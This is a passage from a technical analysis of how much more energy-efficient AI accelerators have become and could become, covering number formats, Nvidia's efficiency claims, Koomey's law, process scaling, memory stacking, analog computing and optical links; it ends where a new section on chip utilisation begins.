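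| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory on the chip | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from a large memory on the chip | 50 |
| Read 32 bits from a separate memory chip | 640 |

Reading a floating-point number from a separate memory chip takes 173 times as much energy as multiplying it. A chip is therefore efficient only if it uses each number many times after reading it. Over 1,000 uses, the read adds 0.64 picojoules per use. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator designed for such reuse, arithmetic took 47% of the energy, and moving data around the chip took the rest.

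A processor also has to fetch each instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it applies to. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction on a GPU, however much arithmetic the instruction does. Nvidia therefore introduced instructions that each do more arithmetic.

| Instruction | Arithmetic energy (picojoules) | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Overhead as a share of the total |
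|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and one addition (16-bit) | 1.5 | 2000% | 95% |
| Four multiplications and four additions | 6 | 500% | 83% |
| Matrix instruction, 16-bit | 110 | 27% | 21% |
| Matrix instruction, 8-bit | 160 | 19% | 16% |

Dally gives the overhead as 2000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The two high figures are relative to the energy used by the arithmetic, but the two low ones fit only as shares of the total energy, so the fall was slightly smaller than a direct comparison of the four figures would indicate. The 16-bit matrix instruction performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions, so each operation uses 1.1 picojoules including overhead, compared with 15.8 for the simple multiply-add, a 14x saving without shorter numbers or better transistors.

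Little of this overhead remains in Nvidia's current GPUs. Dally put it at about 11% in a lecture in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), so removing it entirely would bring a gain of only about 1.1x. The overhead is much larger in ordinary processors. Dally's example is an ARM processor that spends 250 picojoules on an instruction whose actual work, adding two 16-bit integers, takes 0.032 picojoules.

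### The factors behind 1000x

Dally compares the K20X of 2012, which could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which can perform about 4,000 trillion. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which can perform 20,000 trillion. He credits the gains to the following factors.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
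| Number formats | 16x | 32x |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 3x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x |
| Chip area | | 2x |
| Product of the factors | 1000x | 4800x |
| Ratio of the chips' peak speeds | 1015x | 5076x |

The four factors for the H100 are rough estimates, yet their product is exactly 1000. Dally may therefore have calculated the 12.5x gain from complex instructions by dividing 1000 by the other three factors. That gain is still plausible, because his energy figures for instructions imply a saving of about 14x.

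On a logarithmic scale, number formats supplied 40% of the 1000x, complex instructions 37%, the manufacturing process 13% and sparsity 10%. The process's small share is the most surprising, because smaller transistors were the main source of progress for decades. Merritt calls the change "tectonic" in *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of the talk. The industry's process labels went from 28 to 4 nanometres, which suggests a 7x improvement, but Dally calls these numbers "a little bit made up". The spacing of the metal wires on the chip shrank by slightly less than 3x, close to the gain he attributes to the process.

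The K20X used 32-bit numbers for deep learning because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing. Multiplying shorter numbers takes much less energy, because every bit of one number has to be multiplied by every bit of the other. By Horowitz's figures, a multiplication and an addition together take 4.6 picojoules with 32-bit floating-point numbers, 1.5 with 16-bit ones, and 0.3 with 8-bit integers added to a 32-bit total. Going from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers therefore cuts the energy by a factor of 15, close to Dally's 16.

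In the specifications of the P100, A100, H100 and B200, halving the length of the numbers only doubles the peak speed. Going from 32 to 8 bits would therefore bring a 4x gain, and the rest of Dally's 16x depends on what designers do with the energy and space that smaller multipliers free up. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) also counts each halving as a doubling. It calculates that GPU performance rose 1,053x from the P100 to the first Blackwell chip, the B100, and that 263x remains after removing the 4x from shortening numbers from 16 to 4 bits. On Dally's count, those two halvings are worth 8x, which would leave only 132x. The choice of count affects how much of the gain is attributed to number formats and how much to chip design, but not the total.

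Dally's figures for number formats also differ. In his 32x total, he counts the step from 8 to 4 bits as 2x, which matches the B200's specifications. In Singapore he described that step as "almost 4x", which would bring the total to nearly 64x.

### Speed and energy efficiency

The 1000x is a gain in speed per chip, although the abstract in Caltech's *EE Special Seminar* describes it as a gain in efficiency. The efficiency gain is the speed gain divided by the factor by which power rose.

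NVIDIA's K20X has a peak speed of 3.95 trillion 32-bit operations per second (NVIDIA, 2013) and a board power of 235 watts (*Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator*, 2013), which works out to about 17 billion operations per joule. The H100 reaches 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second at up to 700 watts, or 5.7 trillion per joule, according to NVIDIA's H100 data sheet. Speed therefore rose 1002x and power 3.0x, so peak efficiency rose 336x. But the H100's listed speed assumes sparsity and is half as high without it, so the gain for an ordinary model is 168x.

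The H100's other specifications show how much each change added. All of the gains below are relative to the K20X's 32-bit operations per joule.

| Operations on the H100 | Peak speed (trillions per second) | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary instructions | 67 | 5.7x |
| 16-bit, matrix instructions | 990 | 84x |
| 8-bit, matrix instructions | 1,979 | 168x |
| 8-bit, matrix instructions, sparsity | 3,958 | 336x |

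Efficiency at the kind of arithmetic the K20X already did rose only 5.7x in about ten years, or 1.2x a year. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a chip running only its ordinary 32-bit circuits may draw less than its maximum power. Even so, nearly all of the 336x came from switching to a different kind of arithmetic that uses less energy.

Dally's newer comparison separates speed from efficiency. Over 12 years, performance rose 5000x and efficiency rose 1250x, or 1.8x a year, which implies that power quadrupled. Part of the increase in speed came from joining two large dies in the B200, which doubles the work done but also roughly doubles the power used, so it has little effect on efficiency.

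The 1250x may be slightly too high. In *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators* (2021), Dally lists the 2012 chip at 300 watts instead of the 235 in its board specification. If he used 300 watts again, the B200 would draw 1,200 watts. With 235 watts as the starting point instead, power would have risen 5.1x and efficiency about 980x.

### Peak figures and sparsity

These are all peak figures, which a chip reaches only when every arithmetic circuit is busy. Generating text for a single user falls far short of the peak because the chip uses each parameter it fetches in just one multiplication, so its speed is limited by how fast it can read memory.

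Memory has improved much less than arithmetic. The K20X could read 250 gigabytes per second and the H100 can read 3,350, a gain of 13x, or 4.5x per watt. Storing parameters in 8 bits instead of 32 gives another 4x. For a single user, the energy to read one parameter therefore fell about 18x if both chips run at full power, compared with 168x for the arithmetic. The gain for a server that processes many requests together is between the two.

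The factor of 2 for sparsity is harder still to obtain. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip half of the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Trained models don't have this pattern, so developers have to set the parameters closest to zero to exactly zero and then train the model further so that the remaining ones compensate. Anyone who runs a model as its developer released it doesn't benefit from this feature.

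Merritt says that removing half of a neural network's parameters doesn't compromise accuracy, and in 2015 Dally and Song Han found that most of a network's connections were unnecessary. But today's small models store far more information in each parameter than networks did then, so removing half of the parameters probably does more damage.

Sparsity also saves less memory as numbers get shorter, because the chip has to record where the zeros were. There are six ways to choose two positions out of four, so the record takes at least 3 bits. With 16-bit numbers, a group of four shrinks from 64 bits to 35, a saving of 1.8x. With 4-bit numbers, it shrinks from 16 bits to 11, a saving of only 1.5x, so the memory savings from sparsity and shorter numbers don't fully multiply.

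### Gains that engineers can make only once

Number formats and complex instructions together account for 200x of the 1000x gain. Both removed waste from a chip Nvidia had designed for other purposes, and most of that waste is now gone.

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and the two that remain would save less. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, already depends on two techniques for keeping errors small. One is clipping, which limits the range of values the format covers. If most values lie between −0.2 and 0.2 and a few reach 0.8, the format can cover only the inner range and treat the outliers as 0.2. The available levels are then four times closer together, which gives most values the precision of two extra bits but makes the errors larger for the outliers.

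The other technique gives each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. This adds half a bit to each number, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number. A 2-bit format with the same scale factors would use 2.5, which is 1.8x less data than NVFP4 instead of 2x, and a 1-bit format would use 1.5. The algorithmic factor of the forecast may already include some of the remaining gain from using fewer bits.

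Dally is more optimistic and still sees room for "a bunch of doublings", though he told his audience in Singapore that "some of the easy things have been mined" and that the step after 4 bits will be harder. He said formats can go well below 4 bits and coding techniques can even store a symbol in less than one bit on average. His record makes this somewhat more credible, since Nvidia kept finding new one-off gains while the old ones ran out. His 2024 slides predict a further 10x, half of the forecast's 20x, from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but give no date.

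One of Dally's candidates, logarithmic number formats, shows why the next gains may be smaller. These formats store only a number's sign and exponent, which turns multiplication into addition. He estimated in 2021 that a multiply-add takes a sixth as much energy with 6-bit logarithmic numbers as with 8-bit integers. But if arithmetic uses 47% of a chip's energy, as in Nvidia's experimental accelerator, that saving makes the whole chip only 1.6 times as efficient. Since then, 4-bit formats have also overtaken 8-bit integers, so the advantage over current practice would be smaller. Dally says logarithmic numbers have had little commercial success because floating-point numbers are almost as good.

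### Nvidia's 45,000x

Nvidia also makes a much larger claim. In *Sustainable Strides*, Harris writes that its GPUs became 45,000 times more energy-efficient at running large language models in eight years, or 3.8x a year. At that rate, a 1000x gain would take just over five years.

The claim compares the Pascal generation of 2016 with the Blackwell generation of 2024. In a June 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures of 17,000 joules per token for Pascal and 0.4 for Blackwell, according to TechPowerUp's live notes (2024). Their ratio is 42,500, which is consistent with 45,000 allowing for rounding. Huang's training figures were for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, about the size often attributed to GPT-4. If the inference figures are for the same model, the Pascal figure is hypothetical, since nobody ran such a model on Pascal chips in 2016.

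The P100, the Pascal chip, would have been very poorly suited to a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. It has 16 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters at 16 bits each would take 225 chips. At 300 watts each, they would draw 67.5 kilowatts and use 17,000 joules in a quarter of a second. They could read all of the parameters from memory in 0.022 seconds, so even with a single user they would have spent most of the quarter-second waiting, presumably for data from one another. Five B200s, with 192 gigabytes each, could hold the same model at 4 bits per parameter.

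*Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, has a table that helps to separate the chips' contribution from other sources of the gains. It describes a theoretical billion-dollar data centre running a large mixture-of-experts model on each generation of Nvidia GPUs. Its totals work out at about 23,000 joules per token for Pascal and 0.5 for Blackwell, similar to Huang's figures. The gains below come from dividing BOND's totals for tokens and peak arithmetic by the power, and the last column shows the part that peak arithmetic can't explain.

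| Step | Tokens per joule | Peak operations per joule | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal to Volta | 22x | 5.4x | 4.0x |
| Volta to Ampere | 6.8x | 4.6x | 1.5x |
| Ampere to Hopper | 15x | 4.9x | 3.1x |
| Hopper to Blackwell | 21x | 3.2x | 6.8x |
| Pascal to Blackwell | 48,000x | 390x | 125x |

The 390x already includes the gain from shorter number formats, so the remaining 125x has to come from using the chips better, through larger memories, faster links between GPUs and improved software. This part of the gain is largest in the step to Blackwell, where the chips themselves improved least.

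IT Brief New Zealand reports that Nvidia attributes Blackwell's inference gains to linking 72 GPUs in one group, compared with eight in Hopper systems. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters even at 8 bits per parameter. One Blackwell group holds the model easily, but a Hopper system must split it across several groups and send data between them over a slower network.

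The test conditions widen the gap. NVIDIA's page on the GB200 gives a 25x gain in energy efficiency over Hopper for requests with 32,768 tokens of input and a limit of 50 milliseconds per generated token. A slower system has to process fewer requests at a time to meet that limit, so each reading of the parameters serves fewer users. If users could wait longer, Hopper would use less energy per token and Blackwell's advantage would shrink.

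The gain is much smaller for training, where no user is waiting for the next token. Energy Magazine (2026) repeats the 45,000x figure for inference but gives 3,000x for training since 2016. Better chips help with both, so the 15-fold difference suggests that a large part of the inference gain depends on how Nvidia set up the comparison.

The gain is much smaller for a small model serving one user. Suppose a model with 3 billion parameters runs on a P100 with 16-bit parameters and on a B200 with 4-bit ones. The P100 can read 732 gigabytes per second at 300 watts and the B200 8,000 at about 1,200 watts, which is 2.7x more data per joule. Because each parameter is also a quarter of the size, the energy per token falls about 11x. The gain between the same two generations of chips can thus be 11x or 45,000x, depending on the model and the number of users.

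Nvidia's claims have kept growing. A later Nvidia post puts the gain in inference efficiency at 100,000x in ten years, and Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* puts it at 1,000,000x over six generations. The latter attributes this gain to number formats, memory, links between GPUs, software and cooling combined. The forecast by Chen and colleagues includes several of these in its system-level 5x, so such figures don't measure gains from silicon alone.

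## Hardware trends and the room left for a factor of 20

The forecast requires the energy efficiency of silicon to improve 1.35x a year. Computers improved faster than that for most of the twentieth century and slightly more slowly since 2000. For AI accelerator arithmetic, published estimates of the current rate are equivalent to gains of 10x to 82x over ten years. The estimates vary largely because they treat numbers with fewer bits differently.

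### Koomey's law and its slowdown

In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues published *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*. They compared the speed and power draw of computers built between 1946 and 2009 and found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.57 years. This trend, known as Koomey's law, is a gain of 1.56x a year or 83x in ten years, about four times the silicon gain in the forecast.

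In the later decades, most of the gain came from smaller transistors. The energy to switch a transistor is proportional to *C* × *V*², where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and *V* is the voltage. For about thirty years, engineers lowered the voltage in step with the transistor's dimensions, a practice called Dennard scaling. If both shrink to 0.7 of their former value, the energy per switch falls to 0.7³, or 0.34, a gain of 2.9x. Around 2005, the voltage stopped falling at around one volt, because transistors that switch at lower voltages leak more current when they are off. At constant voltage, the same shrink in dimensions gives a gain of only 1.4x.

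Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, which gives 14x in ten years. His *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reports that data from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 lay almost exactly on this trend. These figures are for computers at full output. In typical use, efficiency rose faster, because laptops and similar devices are idle most of the time and engineers greatly reduced the power these devices draw when idle. An accelerator in a busy data centre has less to gain from this because it is idle less often.

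In October 2026 Koomey presented the first results from a new database of processors he is building with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to his *What's next for computing?* (2026), the data through 2025 prove that Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip every two years, is slowing. His main chart shows the average number of transistors on ordinary processors (CPUs) in each year since 1975. It covers neither accelerators nor energy, so it provides little direct evidence about AI, but it confirms that the main source of past gains is weakening. Koomey still sees room for improvement in software and in the design of switches, though he expects that achieving these improvements will require changes in technology, organisation and business models.

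### Current estimates for AI hardware

The research group Epoch AI has published two widely used estimates of how quickly hardware energy efficiency improves. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 43 accelerators and counts only 32-bit arithmetic. It found that operations per joule doubled every 3.0 years (range 2.7 to 3.3). *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers the best GPUs and TPUs and uses their efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic on matrix circuits, which perform many multiplications per instruction.

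Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured the efficiency of whole installations. For 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI when they started up between 2019 and 2025, they divided peak 16-bit speed by the power the data centre requires, including networks and cooling. Efficiency rose 1.34x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Compounded over ten years, that interval widens to between 9x and 36x, so the estimate, though fairly precise, can't settle whether the trend is enough for a factor of 20.

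Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, which draws on data collected for the MIT database. They selected Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit operations per joule rose 55% a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Annual rate | Ten-year multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
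| Koomey and colleagues, 1946–2009 | Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1.56x | 83x |
| Koomey, after 2000 | The same | 1.31x | 14x |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 32-bit arithmetic | 1.26x | 10x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading chips, 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 1.40x | 29x |
| Pilz and colleagues | 16-bit arithmetic, whole data centre | 1.34x | 19x |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Best Nvidia GPU, 16-bit arithmetic | 1.55x | 82x |
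| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Best Nvidia GPU, memory bandwidth per watt | 1.19x | 5.9x |
| The forecast | Silicon | 1.35x | 20x |

The 82x and the 10x are compatible. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so for those years Del Sozzo and colleagues use the 32-bit speed, arguing that the older chips had to emulate 16-bit arithmetic. From 2017 they use the speed of the new matrix circuits. This fairly reflects what buyers who wanted 16-bit arithmetic got, but it includes two changes that Nvidia can't repeat, the addition of 16-bit circuits and the addition of matrix circuits. Epoch AI's 32-bit estimate excludes both changes.

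A comparison of two Nvidia GPUs with matrix circuits agrees with the 32-bit estimate. The V100 of 2017, the first to have such circuits, has a peak of 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 300 watts. The B200 of 2024 reaches 2,500 trillion in its 1,200-watt version. Efficiency therefore rose 5.0x in seven years, or 1.26x a year, which is 10x in ten years. At 1.4x a year, it would have risen 10.5x in those seven years. Chips from other companies don't close this gap. The most efficient one listed by Epoch AI in 2024, Meta's MTIA, reaches 2.1 trillion operations per joule, the same as the B200.

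The estimates also depend on which chips are included. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Epoch AI for giving much weight to rarely used devices and for analysing matrix circuits separately from ordinary ones, although the two compete for space on the chip. Like all the accelerator estimates, their own figures divide theoretical peak performance by rated power. This is a weakness because a GPU can hold the clock speed assumed in its peak figure only briefly, and its rated power is neither its maximum nor its average draw.

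Pilz and colleagues also rely on peak speeds, but they cite a ten-year comparison of conventional supercomputers. The most efficient machine delivered 4.5 billion operations per joule in 2013 and 65 billion in 2023, a 14-fold gain.

New evidence in 2026 has mostly supported the lower rates. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still put the improvement at roughly 40% a year. But gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post that relays figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports that 8-bit operations per joule rose 47% from Nvidia's Hopper chips to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin, the 2026 generation. That is a combined gain of 2.7x in four years, which would compound to 12x in ten. The second step was larger than the first, so the rate may be recovering, but two steps are too few to establish a trend.

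With the number format fixed, the recent rate of progress would give a gain of 10x to 12x in ten years. A factor of 20 would require either faster progress or another change like the move to matrix circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates in their study will continue, because much of the gain came from short-term measures such as using shorter number formats and joining several dies in one GPU.

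The outlook for memory is worse. The amount of data that Nvidia's best GPUs can read per joule rose only 19% a year, or 5.9x in ten years. For a model that serves a single user, this figure is a better guide than any of the estimates for arithmetic.

### Physical limits

Physics leaves much more room than a factor of 20. The most general limit comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

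*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A B200 at its 4-bit peak, without the doubling for sparsity, uses about 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough to erase 42 million bits at the Landauer limit. A 4-bit multiplication discards a few dozen bits at most. A computer that never erased anything could in principle go below the limit, but commercial AI chips erase bits as they compute.

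No ordinary chip can approach Landauer's limit, because a transistor needs far more energy than that to switch reliably and to charge the wires attached to it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates a limit for CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all of today's chips, by adding up the minimum energy for switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which it puts at about 200 times the efficiency of existing processors. Compared with the B200's peak of 8.3 × 10¹² operations per joule, the remaining room is larger, about 560x.

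At the forecast's 1.35x a year, a gain of 200x would take nearly 18 years. Conventional chips could therefore deliver the whole silicon factor by 2035 without reaching this limit. However, progress usually slows well before a limit, as it did when voltages stopped falling. The estimate also covers only processors, not separate memory chips.

The energy needed to move a bit hardly falls as transistors shrink, although it has no minimum comparable to Landauer's limit. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre in every generation, because capacitance depends more on the proportions of the wire and its spacing than on its size. Raising the wire from 0 to 0.7 volts takes *C* × *V*², or about 0.1 picojoules per millimetre. A signal that crosses 20 millimetres of a large chip uses about 2 picojoules, some 17 times as much as a 4-bit operation on the B200.

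Fetching data from outside the chip takes even more energy. O'Connor, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017), in *Fine-Grained DRAM*, estimated that reading from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an accelerator, takes about 3.9 picojoules per bit. At that rate, reading a 4-bit parameter takes about 65 times as much energy as multiplying by it and adding the result. In *AI & Energy*, Apte and Grupen-Shemansky, two members of the chip industry association SEMI, draw the usual conclusion that designers should keep data as local as possible.

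### Smaller transistors and lower voltages

TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, states how much power each new process saves when a circuit runs at the same speed as before. A 30% saving makes the circuit 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, times as efficient.

| TSMC process | Compared with | Stated power saving | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3E (3 nm) | N5 (5 nm) | About a third | 1.5x |
| N2 (2 nm) | N3E | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43x |
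| A14 (1.4 nm), due in 2028 | N2 | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43x |
| All three steps | N5 | | 2.7–3.1x |

Between N2 and A14, TSMC plans a process called A16, which supplies power from the back of the chip and uses 15 to 20% less power than an improved version of N2. Samsung gives similar figures for its 2-nanometre process, with 25% better power efficiency than its previous generation. Intel's figure for its 18A process is up to 15% more performance per watt.

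New processes take years to reach accelerators. TSMC began 3-nanometre production in 2022, but Nvidia's data-centre GPUs moved to it only with Rubin in 2026. On that schedule, A14 would reach accelerators around 2032, and at most one further generation would follow by 2035. If that generation saved as much energy as the one before it, the total gain would be 3.6x to 4.4x. Measured from Blackwell, the gain would be somewhat smaller, because Blackwell already uses an improved version of the 5-nanometre process.

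These are manufacturers' figures for favourable circuits, and all of the A14 figures are projections. Designers also tend to use part of the saving to increase speed. On-chip memory benefits less than logic. In slides from January 2026, the computer architect John Hennessy of Stanford University lists the slow shrinking of this memory among the hurdles for AI hardware and shows that the time between process generations is growing. He also writes that the "easy gains" for specialised chips in general are "largely harvested".

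Gopalakrishnan, a co-author of the forecast, is more pessimistic than TSMC about transistors below 2 nanometres, and his doubts cover density, cost and performance as well as energy. If he is right, the gain from smaller transistors will stop at about 2x, and other changes will have to multiply it by 10 to reach the factor of 20. If TSMC's savings continue, they will have to supply only about 5x.

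He worked on low-precision chips at IBM, so he is also well placed to judge how little room is left for reducing numerical precision further. If these gains are nearly exhausted, that is a serious problem for the forecast, because the historical trend of 1.4x a year includes them.

A less discussed option is to lower the voltage. Switching energy is proportional to *V*², so halving the voltage cuts it by a factor of four, but the transistors become much slower. Keller and colleagues at Nvidia (2022) built a small 5-nanometre test chip for AI inference that achieved between 17 and 95.6 trillion operations per joule. The highest figure, for 4-bit numbers at 0.46 volts, is over ten times the B200's 4-bit peak. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, similarly expect 100 trillion operations per joule from next-generation technology.

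The test chip shows that conventional digital circuits can still become much more efficient, but its figure excludes the large external memory and fast links that a data-centre GPU needs. A slower chip also does less work over its lifetime, so an operator has to buy more of them. As long as chips cost more than the electricity they use, most buyers will prefer speed, and this source of efficiency will remain largely unused.

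### Stacking memory on logic

Stacking chips saves energy by shortening the wires between them. HBM already stacks memory dies, but the stack sits next to the processor, so every bit travels several millimetres sideways. The next step is to put memory directly on the processor. A vertical connection 20 micrometres long has a hundredth of the capacitance of a 2-millimetre wire. A stack can also have many thousands of connections per square millimetre, so each can run slowly, without the high-power circuits that fast signals require.

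Bai and colleagues (2020) bonded a memory die to a logic die and measured 0.88 picojoules per bit for the interface between them. The estimate for HBM is 4.4 times higher, but it includes work inside the memory dies that stacking doesn't remove, so the comparison overstates the saving. AMD already sells processors with extra memory bonded on top or underneath. That memory is SRAM, which is fast but takes up much more space per bit than the DRAM in HBM, so it can hold only a tiny part of a large model.

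A more ambitious approach builds memory and transistors layer by layer on a single wafer. Subhasish Mitra of Stanford, another co-author of the forecast, presented such a chip with colleagues in December 2025. It was made in a commercial US factory and, in their tests, outperformed comparable flat chips by about four times. Their simulations of taller versions showed gains of up to twelve times on AI workloads, and they see a path to gains of 100 to 1,000 times.

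That last range refers to the energy-delay product, the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes. A 1000x gain in this product could come from 32x less energy and 32x less time, so it does not imply a 1000x gain in operations per joule. Only the fourfold gain comes from hardware, and it is a gain in performance.

Heat is the most serious obstacle. The processor in a stack heats the memory above it, and DRAM loses its contents faster when hot, so it has to refresh them more often. In late 2025, researchers at imec, a Belgian chip research institute, simulated a GPU with HBM on top of it. The GPU's peak temperature reached 140.7°C, about twice the 69.1°C it reached with the memory beside it. Design changes brought the peak down to 70.8°C, but one of them, halving the GPU's clock speed, slowed training by 28%. Chen and colleagues suggest "thermal scaffolding", structures of heat-conducting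 material inside the stack. They also list power delivery, testing, cost per bit and yield as obstacles. Yield is the share of chips that work, and it falls with every added layer if one bad die can ruin a whole stack.

### Computing inside the memory

In-memory computing avoids some of the movement of data altogether. In the classic analog design, each memory cell stores a parameter as an electrical conductance *G*, and the chip applies each input as a voltage *V*. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is *G* × *V*. The currents of all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire:

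*I* = *G*₁ × *V*₁ + *G*₂ × *V*₂ + … + *G*ₙ × *V*ₙ

One reading of the current thus replaces *n* multiplications and additions, and the parameters stay in the memory. The chip then has to convert the current into a digital number, and each additional bit of precision makes the converter use considerably more power.

*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM, 2023) reports up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule on a chip with 35 million cells. That is 4.4 times the H100's 8-bit peak of 2.8 trillion, although the analog chip is less precise. The chip is also small, and the team needed five of them for a speech model with 45 million parameters. At the same number of parameters per chip, GPT-OSS-120B would need about 13,000. Chen and colleagues write that noise, drift and non-linear behaviour "remain largely unresolved barriers"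 for large arrays of many new memory types.

To avoid some of these problems, Gopalakrishnan's company, EnCharge AI, uses an analog design that adds up charges on metal capacitors instead of currents through memory cells. A capacitor's value depends mainly on its shape, which a factory can control well, so the results vary less from cell to cell. According to his slides, the accuracy is identical to that of 8-bit digital arithmetic.

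The same slides give 150 trillion 8-bit operations per joule demonstrated on a 16-nanometre chip and 375 trillion projected for a more advanced process. The claimed advantage over rival products is more than 20x, but the rivals in the chart range from 7 to 35 trillion, so the demonstrated advantage over the best of them is only 4.3x. The 375 trillion figure assumes a 2.5x gain from smaller transistors, which would not necessarily be below 2 nanometres.

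All of these figures cover only the multiply-and-add circuits. EnCharge's first product, a laptop card announced in 2025, offers 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts, or 24 trillion per joule. That is about a sixth of the demonstrated figure for the circuits alone. It is still well above the 8-bit peak of any data-centre GPU, but those GPUs also power much faster memory and links.

EnCharge's more efficient multiplication saves little energy when the chip runs a language model for a single user, because it still has to fetch the parameters from separate memory. According to the slides, the design is optimised for computing and not for storage, and parameters move in and out as they would on a digital chip. This makes it flexible enough to run large models.

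Gopalakrishnan proposes other changes alongside analog computing, which he doesn't claim is enough by itself. He sets a target of less than 1 picojoule per bit for the links between chips and suggests 3D stacking to bring memory closer. He also wants to extend analog computing to training. He expects a shift from models that write one token at a time to diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once. Each reading of the parameters would then serve many tokens, so arithmetic, where EnCharge has its advantage, would matter more.

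His employer has a commercial interest in this programme. EnCharge AI's *The Efficiency Imperative* argues that reducing demand for power is better than only building more supply, which is also a reason to buy its chips. Doubts about smaller transistors and lower-precision numbers help EnCharge too, because its digital rivals depend on both. The doubts could still be right, since Del Sozzo and colleagues, who don't sell chips, also think further cuts in the number of bits are an implausible source of long-term progress.

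### Optical links

An electrical signal weakens as it travels, and the loss grows with distance and speed. Light in a glass fibre loses almost nothing over the length of a data centre, so nearly all the energy goes into converting the signal at each end. Today's data centres convert the signal in plug-in modules at the edge of a switch, so it must first travel through several centimetres of copper to reach them. Co-packaged optics move the conversion next to the chip.

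Nvidia says that in its commercial equipment this reduces the power of a connection carrying 1.6 trillion bits per second from 30 to 9 watts, or from 19 to 5.6 picojoules per bit. In the laboratory, Daudlin and colleagues (2025) stacked an electronic chip on an optical one and measured 0.12 picojoules per bit for the transmitter and receiver together, well below Gopalakrishnan's target of 1. A complete link also needs a laser and circuits that prepare the data, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that combining optical parts with electronics at scale is still difficult.

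If links account for 10% of the energy per task, making them ten times as efficient brings a direct overall gain of only 1.1x. The indirect gain could be larger, because better links let more accelerators share one model, so that each holds fewer parameters and can process larger batches, as in Nvidia's 72-GPU systems.

### Combining the gains

Amdahl's law also limits what these technologies can save together. Suppose that half of an accelerator's energy goes into its own circuits and half into memory. Smaller transistors might make the circuits 4x as efficient, and new designs or lower voltages might add 5x, for a total of 20x. If stacking makes memory 4x as efficient, the whole accelerator improves by:

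1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 20 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 6.7x

Even with perfectly efficient circuits, the gain would be 8x. To reach 20x overall, memory would have to improve by 20x as well, which is several times the improvement demonstrated with stacking. Storing parameters in 2 bits instead of 4 would halve the data and raise the total from 6.7x to 11x. This assumes that models would still work well enough at 2 bits and that the algorithmic factor does not already include the saving.

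The remaining 3x, or 1.8x with shorter parameters, would have to come from using chips better, which the forecast's silicon factor includes.

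## Utilisation and system-level engineering: the factor of 5

Better chips alone don't achieve the full silicon factor, so higher utilisation has to make up the difference. It would also have to supply much of the separate 5x for systems. The forecast therefore depends on how much energy higher utilisation can save, and on counting that saving only once.

Chen and colleagues put utilisation at 5 to 20% today and aim for at least 60%, which would multiply it by 3 to 12. The energy saving would be much smaller, because a chip that does more work also draws more power.

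### Why chips run far below their peak

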